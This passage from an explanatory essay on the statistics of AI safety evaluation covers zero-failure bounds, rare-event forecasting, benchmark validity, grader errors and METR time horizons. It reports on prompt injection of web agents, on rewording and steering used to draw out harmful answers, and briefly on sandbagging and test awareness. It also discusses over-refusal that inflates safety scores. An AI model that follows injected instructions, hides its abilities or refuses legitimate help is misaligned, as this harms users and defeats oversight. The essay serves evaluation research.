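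The output is a probability distribution, so a developer can report the probability that a success rate is above a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% threshold. If the developer reported only a score, 24.9% would look harmless and 25.1% dangerous. A follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared four methods on an agent benchmark. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a bootstrap that accounted for the grouping.

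Stable estimates can still be wrong. If a model fails at nine kinds of hacking task but is good at a tenth, partial pooling pulls the estimate for the tenth down towards the others, even though the tenth is the one that matters for risk. The pull is strongest when there are few results for that kind of task.

Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one, a rule that is also too generous for safety decisions. A tiny test produces a wide interval, which can easily contain a narrow one, so a developer could make a new model appear no more dangerous than the last by testing it very little.

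### What a clean record shows

Tests for harmful behaviour often end with no failures at all. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With no failures in 300 trials the bound is 1%, so the result is compatible with about 10,000 failures in a million uses. (This bound puts the whole 5% on one side, which makes it a little lower than the upper end of a two-sided exact interval.)

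Medicine has long had this problem with new treatments. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 article that urged doctors to report upper bounds for complications they had not yet seen. The 2026 paper also covers watching for many kinds of failure at once. If a developer checks for 20 behaviours and sees none of them in n trials, each bound of 3/n has its own chance of being wrong. A simple correction doubles the bounds to about 6/n so that all 20 hold together with 95% confidence.

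*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand prompts would have a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a set of requests that models should refuse. Bringing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts. The largest benchmark in the review has 2,100, which would still leave a chance of about 12%.

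To show that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A model would probably not pass this test unless its true failure rate were well below one in a million. At a true rate of one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. For an 80% chance, its true rate must be about one in 13 million. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

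The grader's errors start to matter at this scale. If the grader catches only half of the real failures, the true bound is twice as high as the calculated one. If it wrongly flags one safe output in a thousand, three million trials produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

A prior cannot make up for missing trials. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 97% if the failure rate is one in 10,000 and 99.97% if it is one in a million, so a clean record hardly favours either rate. A Bayesian analysis that strongly prefers the lower rate gets that preference mostly from its prior.

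The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, but the trials behind developers' published counts often aren't independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited one selected zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google's was a count of challenges, each attempted 5 to 30 times depending on its complexity. A reported 0% is even harder to interpret when the number of trials isn't given, because two failures in 500 also round to 0%.

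The difference can be large. Suppose the 300 clean trials were 30 runs on each of ten prompts. If each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the tester has effectively made ten observations, and the upper bound on the share of bad prompts is 26%.

### When someone can try again

An average failure rate describes one use. Someone who wants a failure can keep trying, and with a chance p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is:

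1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 1% chance of failure per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 attempts. This assumes the chance is 1% on every attempt, which an average of 1% doesn't guarantee. One model might fail 1% of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

| Use | Fails 1% of the time on every prompt | Always fails on 1% of prompts |
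|---|---|---|
| One random prompt, sent once | 1% | 1% |
| One random prompt, sent 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| 100 random prompts, each sent once | 63% | 63% |

Only repeated runs can tell these apart, as with the two models that both averaged 42%. Limits on repeated requests would help with the first model but do little against someone who varies the prompt, and they would not apply to an attacker who has downloaded the model.

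Two scores are common for repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of items on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. When "success" means obtaining a harmful answer, pass@k measures how often an attacker who can try k times would get one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive uncertainty estimates for both scores and for the plain average, and separate noise between runs from differences between tasks.

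Real models have small but non-zero failure rates on many prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to five small open models, without trying to get around their safety training. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the prompts. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples per prompt reached about 1,000, when the ranking reversed.

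Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, at random, would flag at least one answer on 63% of the prompts even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge was more accurate than that, unless its error rate differed greatly between models. Even so, "at least one in 10,000" is much more sensitive to these mistakes than an average is.

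### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers can rarely run millions of trials, so they need a way to learn more from a few hundred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, proposed a method that can work even when no failures occur in the test.

Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in one run. If no prompt produces the behaviour during testing, the results don't distinguish a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance from one with a one-in-a-trillion chance. For most of their experiments, they chose one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated the probability that the model would write it by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This takes little compute and can measure chances far too small to find by sampling. But it leaves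 out every other wording of the same information, so the result is only a proxy for the real risk.

The next step converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a trillion has a score of −3.3. One in a million gives −2.6, 1% gives −1.5 and 50% gives 0.4. The score spreads out tiny probabilities and has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate.

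The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores:

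log S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line with a negative slope a. The tester fits it to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares and ignores the rest, because ordinary prompts reveal little about the worst ones. In a deployment with n prompts, the worst should score at about the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving gives the forecast, and a final step turns the score back into a probability:

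ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of −5 and gives the worst of 900 prompts a score of −1.9, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.12%. With 90,000 prompts, log n increases by 4.6, so the score rises by 4.6/5 to about −0.98, and the forecast probability for the worst prompt is about 7%. With a slope of −4 it would be 12%, and with −6 about 4.5%. Ten points determine the slope, so chance differences between test sets can change the forecast considerably.

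Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics and used small subsets to forecast the results on much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. A baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. This difference is important because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

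The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by no more than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The same line can forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, which may be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. Forecasts based on 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller and more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and searched them for key information. The method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more often than not in 75% of cases in this check.

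The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A developer can get closer to this by drawing test prompts from past use, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model and users find new things to do with it. A forecast from ordinary prompts would miss a new attack even if the line fitted well. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but a billion prompts is a million times the size of a 1,000-prompt test, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far. The forecasts also have no error bars.

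### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the reliance on one fixed sentence, by estimating the chance that a prompt produces any answer a judge would call harmful. Direct sampling is wasteful when that chance is small. If it is one in 10,000, then 1,000 samples have a 90% chance of containing no harmful answer.

Their solution is importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it writes, so that it refuses less often. They sample answers from the unsafe version and correct for having done so:

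estimated probability = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, P(x) is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 200 times in 1,000, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. This estimate is based on 200 harmful answers, whereas 1,000 samples taken directly from the original model would probably have included none.

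The unsafe version must stay fairly close to the original. With too much steering, it mostly writes answers that the original would almost never produce, and a few answers with large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' token probabilities and switch to the original model after the first part of an answer. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by testing different settings on a tenth of the prompts.

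On tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the direct estimates came from 10,000 samples per prompt, so at one in 10,000 they rest on about one harmful answer. The method also produces much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, which have not been checked directly. If the original model has a way of misbehaving that the unsafe version rarely shows, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

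The estimates took less computation, which allowed Angell and colleagues to study the effect of rewording. They had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 prompts, without trying to trick the target model. For one prompt to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A developer who tests only one wording of each request, even with thousands of runs, may therefore miss most of the risk.

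The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers have but outside testers often lack. The experiments covered only single exchanges with small models that don't reason before they answer. Extending the method to long conversations would require a simulated user, and testers would also have to assume that this user behaves realistically.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst prompt in a set they had not tested. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts whose chance of a harmful answer is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is:

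1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The forecasts fitted well, but forecasting a real deployment would be harder. The researchers split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, using 30% for the estimates and 70% as the "deployment", so the deployment was only slightly more than twice as large as the sample behind the estimates. Nearly every request also had paraphrases in both groups, so the result is weak evidence of how well the forecasts would work for new kinds of requests.

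## Whether a benchmark measures the risk it is named for

A developer can estimate a failure rate precisely and still learn little about a risk if the test counts the wrong failures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) traces the idea to psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of personality and other traits that nobody can observe directly. Safety and hacking ability cannot be observed directly either.

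### Refusal as a measure of safety

Many safety tests send a model harmful requests and report the share it refuses. This refusal rate is easy to measure and adequate for a narrow claim, such as that the model refuses a particular set of 300 requests. It is a poor measure of safety in general, because a program that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would get a perfect score.

In November 2026, Anthropic argued that a model could get a good safety score by refusing every question about suicide while offering no support and no route to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that in such a case "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

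A better measure would count both kinds of failure. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking its grants, Anthropic asks for tests that record both harmful compliance (giving a response that harms the user) and over-refusal (declining or hedging when the model should respond). It also asks for cases of differing severity, with results for each level. For its own tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic wrote three groups of messages: clearly concerning, such as a user in crisis asking about methods; benign, such as questions about prevention research; and ambiguous, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress.

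Suppose a test has 100 requests for dangerous details and 100 messages that deserve help. A program that refuses everything gives no harmful answers but fails all 100 people who needed help. A more careful model gives four harmful answers and fails eight of those people. The program ranks first by refusal rate on the dangerous requests, at 100% to 96%. Adding up the errors would reverse the ranking, at 100 to 12, but a single total counts every error equally, and four sets of instructions for self-harm may do more damage than eight needless refusals. The developer should therefore report the two counts separately. It also has to define "help". For someone in crisis, a grader might check whether the reply recognises the distress, withholds methods, offers support and points to a person who can help.

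### Evidence that a test is valid

Narrowing the error bar on a benchmark score does not help show whether the benchmark measures the risk it is named for. The program that refuses everything scores 100% on every run, so it is the best model on the test by any measure of consistency, but consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing.

Content validity is whether a test's items represent all the important parts of its subject. A refusal test made up of blunt requests, for example, leaves out people who disguise what they want. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. The AIME, a school contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses these problems can't show how a model handles large numbers, which is hard for language models.

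A benchmark has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing. Two benchmarks that both measure refusal of harmful requests, for example, should rank models in roughly the same order. A benchmark has discriminant validity if it does not agree strongly with tests of different things. A test of bias that ranks models in the same order as a test of reasoning may be measuring reasoning.

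Predictive validity is a test's ability to forecast real outcomes. It is the kind of validity closest to what a developer needs, but it is almost impossible to establish for the worst risks, because nobody can wait for a series of biological attacks and compare them with test scores. Developers have still relied heavily on benchmarks to assess biological risk. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the biological risk tests in companies' model cards and found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It concluded that models soon reach top scores on such sets and that the implications for actual risk are uncertain.

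### How often benchmark papers supply it

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword and then to 522 with a language model, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Only 16.0% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The benchmark was compared with others on a similar subject in 35.2% of the papers and with a more realistic setting in 31.2%.

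Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, for example, often targeted qualities that people understand in different ways, such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

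Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found large gaps in coverage. Of these, 68% test isolated exchanges of one message and one reply, so they would miss a user who draws out harmful information a little at a time. Some 81% test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and only 38% take their definitions from an established framework, regulation or standard. They add that halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users, since hardly anyone has checked how the scale relates to harm.

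Neither review shows how many benchmarks are invalid, since a test may be valid even if its authors never checked. Estimating that number requires data on how models score.

### Safety tests that disagree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected such data by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure and dropped eight that barely separated the models or gave results too sensitive to answer format. They then calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models.

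Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly agreed, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. Among tests of refusal, of bias, and of the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were near zero or negative, so a model that looked good on one test could look mediocre or bad on another. Desai and colleagues checked this by fitting two versions of a statistical model to individual answers. One version gave each AI model a single underlying trait for both benchmarks in a pair, and the other gave it a separate trait for each. They then measured how well each version predicted answers held back from the fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate traits improved the prediction by 0.012 for pairs with the same ability label and by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label.

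Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the correlation was strong. A high refusal score therefore partly reflects a tendency to refuse requests of any kind, as in the invented example.

Some benchmarks appear to measure something other than the risk they are named for. BBQ, a bias benchmark, asks about ambiguous situations, such as whether a man or a woman who go to the gym together is the strong one, when the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (average difference in correlation 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report it as the only bias result for a new model, so an apparent improvement in bias may just reflect better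 reasoning.

The scoring method also matters. In a joint analysis, two benchmarks that both used a language model as the judge ranked models similarly, whether or not they covered the same concept. Once Desai and colleagues accounted for the use of a judge, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. Two safety tests may therefore agree because their judges score answers in similar ways.

Agreement among ability benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because large models do better at almost everything. A test of legal knowledge and a test of arithmetic will agree even though they measure different things. Kearns applied the standard statistical method for extracting hidden abilities to results from a public leaderboard and found one dominant factor, which seemed to stand for model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence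 scores, allowing for measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar tasks better than an existing method based on size trends.

Agent benchmarks show even less agreement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 of them and ran 12 models on four. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. The result was 0.10 (p = 0.94). The four benchmarks cover three different risks, including obeying harmful requests and following instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or email, so some disagreement is natural. A check with 12 models would also miss weak agreement. But a developer that calls its agent "safer" based on one of these benchmarks has little reason to expect the same result from another.

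A model can also score as safe only because it isn't capable enough to do harm. In WASP, a web-agent benchmark covered by the review, agents started following attackers' hidden instructions in up to 86% of cases but often weren't capable enough to finish the attack. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". A test that counts only completed attacks would overstate these agents' resistance, and a more capable model could do much worse.

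Weak correlations do not prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues compare safety with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Refusing to help a bomb-maker and refusing to insult a stranger may likewise be separate traits. If so, a developer can't use one test, or the average of them all, to measure overall safety, even if each test is sound.

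### Test items seen in training

Even a well-designed test can lose its validity after publication. Companies train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the test's questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it lets a model score well from memory.

Training-data contamination usually raises a benchmark score, but whether this makes the model look safer or more dangerous depends on the test. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests it has never seen, and its training data included half of a benchmark's requests along with the expected refusals. If it refuses all of the requests in that half and 90% of the rest, it scores 95%, so its failure rate appears to be 5% instead of 10%. On a test of hacking tasks, contamination would make the model look more dangerous. The error bar doesn't reflect either error because both are systematic.

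The best check for contamination is a set of new items that the developer has kept private. Rewording old items also helps. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or just changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically. Reusing items from earlier benchmarks makes contamination more likely, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reused at least some.

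Answers can also leak during a test if the agent has access to the web. After publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Anthropic found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The leaks had little effect in this case, but Anthropic had to find them and rerun the problems to know that.

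### When false alarms outnumber the behaviour

Graders can introduce systematic error too. For a benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues had a language model grade the replies and compared its grades with an expert's on 30 of them. The two agreed exactly on 77% (95% Wilson interval 59% to 88%). Most disagreements arose when the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words, so such a grader would tend to misjudge veiled messages especially.

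For rare behaviours, false positives are the bigger problem. The rate that a grader reports is:

measured rate = true rate × share of real cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Real figures for one grader appear in Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. After replying, Claude assesses whether the conversation may involve harm. On Claude Fable 5 this check caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. If that means 1% of harmless conversations, a million conversations would give these results:

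| True rate of harm | Correct flags | False flags | Measured rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 1.77% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 1.08% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 1.01% | 0.8% |

In the last row, the measured rate is about 100 times the true rate. The model in the row above has ten times the true rate of harm, but its measured rate is only 0.07 percentage points higher. If the safest model's false-positive rate were 1.1% while the other two stayed at 1%, its measured rate would be 1.11%, and it would look worse than the model in the row above.

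A developer could subtract the expected false alarms, but only if it knew the false-positive rate very accurately. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 harmless conversations checked by hand. Having people review the flagged conversations usually takes less work and is closer to how Anthropic uses the system, which flags conversations for investigation and doesn't block anything. Review removes false alarms but cannot recover the 22% of cases that the grader missed. The 78% figure also measures only agreement with another classifier, which makes mistakes too.

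The term "false-positive rate" can mislead because it is used for two different quantities. In ToolEmu, an agent benchmark in which GPT-4 simulates the tools, human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it flagged to be real risks. Li, Fung and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% a false-positive rate, but it is a share of the flags, while the 1% in the calculation is a share of harmless conversations. The grader in the last row of the table has a false-positive rate of 1% when measured as a share of harmless conversations and more than 99% when measured as a share of flags.

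### The view from people who build benchmarks

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who have built safety benchmarks in universities or companies. The developers saw benchmarks mainly as a way to guide and measure progress and to compare models across the industry. One added that companies could be held to account with tests they had not designed. The interviewees working in industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests, attempts to break safeguards, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Two of the five doubted that published safety scores mean much, and one of these two saw the scores partly as public relations.

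Experts disagree about what harm is, which is part of the difficulty. One interviewee, who built a mental health benchmark, needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling before clinicians agreed well enough. He and another developer treated disagreement as a problem to overcome. A third thought it reflected real differences, for example in what people in different parts of the world regard as a stereotype, and wanted benchmarks to capture that range. If experts remain divided over a reply after careful discussion, a developer should report the division, because labelling the reply "safe" or "unsafe" hides it. Agreement with any one expert is then also a poor measure of a grader's accuracy.

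External validity, or whether a result holds in real use, is hard to maintain because harms change. One developer mentioned a recent wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and another described online communities that keep finding new ways around safeguards. But the interviewees worried more about leaked test items, measures that lose their value once people aim for them, and saturation, when every model scores near the top. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) supports the last worry, citing an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

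Only one of the five benchmark builders updates his benchmark regularly, and he estimates an expiry date for each set of questions he publishes. The others had made no updates and planned none. They lacked time and money, and one had given up a plan to maintain his benchmark because he never learned whether anyone used it. Five people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the field, but their reasons help explain why outdated tests stay in circulation. Li, Tang and colleagues want benchmark builders to receive regular feedback from deployed systems, which would require companies to reveal more about their internal tests. Companies rarely share these tests, so outsiders have little way to check whether they measure the right thing either.

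## Test conditions and conditions of use

A test can measure the right ability and still mislead about what a model will do after release, because users work under different conditions from testers. An agent that repairs software well in a prepared exercise may be little help on a real project, so benchmarks often overstate how useful a model is. The same benchmark can also understate how dangerous the model is, because a tester with an hour and basic tools may see much less ability than an attacker with a month and better tools.

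### Which way each condition pushes the score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists five systematic differences between its software tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes at length in *Against the METR graph*. In the tests, a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and the surroundings seldom change unless the agent acts on them. Most of these differences make the tasks easier than real work, while limits on time, tools and attempts usually make them harder.

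| Usual test condition | Condition in real use | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, self-contained task | Vague goals, and background that only insiders know | Too high |
| A program checks the result | People also judge quality and fit | Too high |
| No other people or agents | Colleagues, rivals or defenders respond | Too high |
| Mistakes are cheap | One mistake can end the attempt | Too high |
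| Surroundings stay still | Conditions change during the work | Too high |
| Fixed budget, tools and number of attempts | Users can spend more, improve the tools and retry | Too low |

METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and rated its tasks on them. In its original early-2025 study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Automatic scoring also has a large effect. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues in which project maintainers would have rejected half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench's automatic checks.

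A developer can't discount every benchmark score on the grounds that real work is messier than the test, because some dangerous work isn't messy. Someone who searches published code for security flaws has a target that doesn't change, can check automatically whether an attack works, and loses little by failing. A hacking benchmark closely resembles this work, but it is much less like breaking into a live company network, where defenders respond and one clumsy step may give the intruder away. How much to discount a score therefore depends on which attack the developer is worried about.

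### When a model can do more than the test shows

Under-elicitation is a failure to draw out all that a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of a common type. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies an agent with tools and manages its steps. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

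Test scores can also depend on the computing budget. The log-analysis paper cites work on hacking agents whose performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens they used, so each tenfold increase in tokens produced a similar gain. Developers who report scores at several budgets rather than one let readers see whether performance was still rising at the largest budget tested.

Testers have several ways to strengthen elicitation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR does this in its own tests. Staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, choose the scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it on a separate, larger set to avoid tuning the setup to the tasks that count. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens. Developers can go further by testing versions without safety training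 or by training a copy specifically for the dangerous task. Training on the task can also counter deliberate underperformance, but only where people can supply examples of success, which they can't do for an attack that no human has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show a lower bound on ability but never an upper one, because no principled method can show that elicitation was as good as possible. A later scaffold or round of training might succeed where the testers failed. They are right that failed attempts cannot prove a limit, but such attempts are still some evidence of one. That evidence is stronger if the score stays flat while testers add money, tools and training than if it is still rising.

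To assess misuse risk, testers need to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, but they don't need to find its absolute limit. Access to unsafeguarded versions and special training helps them. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle but doubt that current testing achieves it. Testers lose their advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. The advantage also doesn't help with a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out. Models may also notice that they are being tested, a separate problem that makes this one worse.

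### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known attempt to express test scores in terms of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It describes how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

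METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight. The horizon for any other success rate follows from h and β. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

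For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon is only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours.

The width comes mostly from a shortage of long tasks. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve very shallow. The predicted success rate is 60% on 6-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks, so if the model's true success rate on long tasks were ten points higher or lower than METR observed, the horizon would double or halve. An error of that size is ordinary, because only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and a rate based on 31 tasks can have a standard error of about nine points even if the tasks are independent. No task takes longer than about 30 hours, so the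 upper end of the interval lies beyond anything METR tested.

METR computes the interval with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. Some resamples leave out the few tasks that the model fails, so they contain almost no data to limit how high the estimate can go. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

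### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers the choice of tasks and the scatter between runs, but not METR's choice of curve or errors in the human times. METR (2026) examined both in an analysis of its modelling assumptions, after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting that had made the curves too shallow and so raised the 50% horizons of recent models. Correcting the mistake lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

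Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

The human times are also rough. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. This matters most for the longest tasks, because a task can look long partly by chance, and METR had human timings for only five of its 31 long tasks. Correcting for this noise might lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR calls the correction very uncertain.

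Excluding publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change was within 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all the difference came from a handful of optimisation problems, a type of task that Opus 4.6 does unusually well elsewhere too. With only private tasks and a correction for noisy timings, the estimate is 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the bottom of the published interval.

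### The dispute over the tasks

Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and argues that the results on the messy half of them should have been the headline. He is much more concerned about how METR collected its human times. METR recruited people largely through its staff's professional networks and had about three successful timings per task. It paid by the hour, which could reward slowness, though it also paid bonuses for speed. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and is little evidence of reliability.

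METR (2026) concedes much of this in a note on the measure's limits. METR warns that people overstate the measure's precision and that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. METR also says that a new hire or freelancer could do its 2-hour tasks in 2 hours, but that someone who knew the project would be faster. Measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

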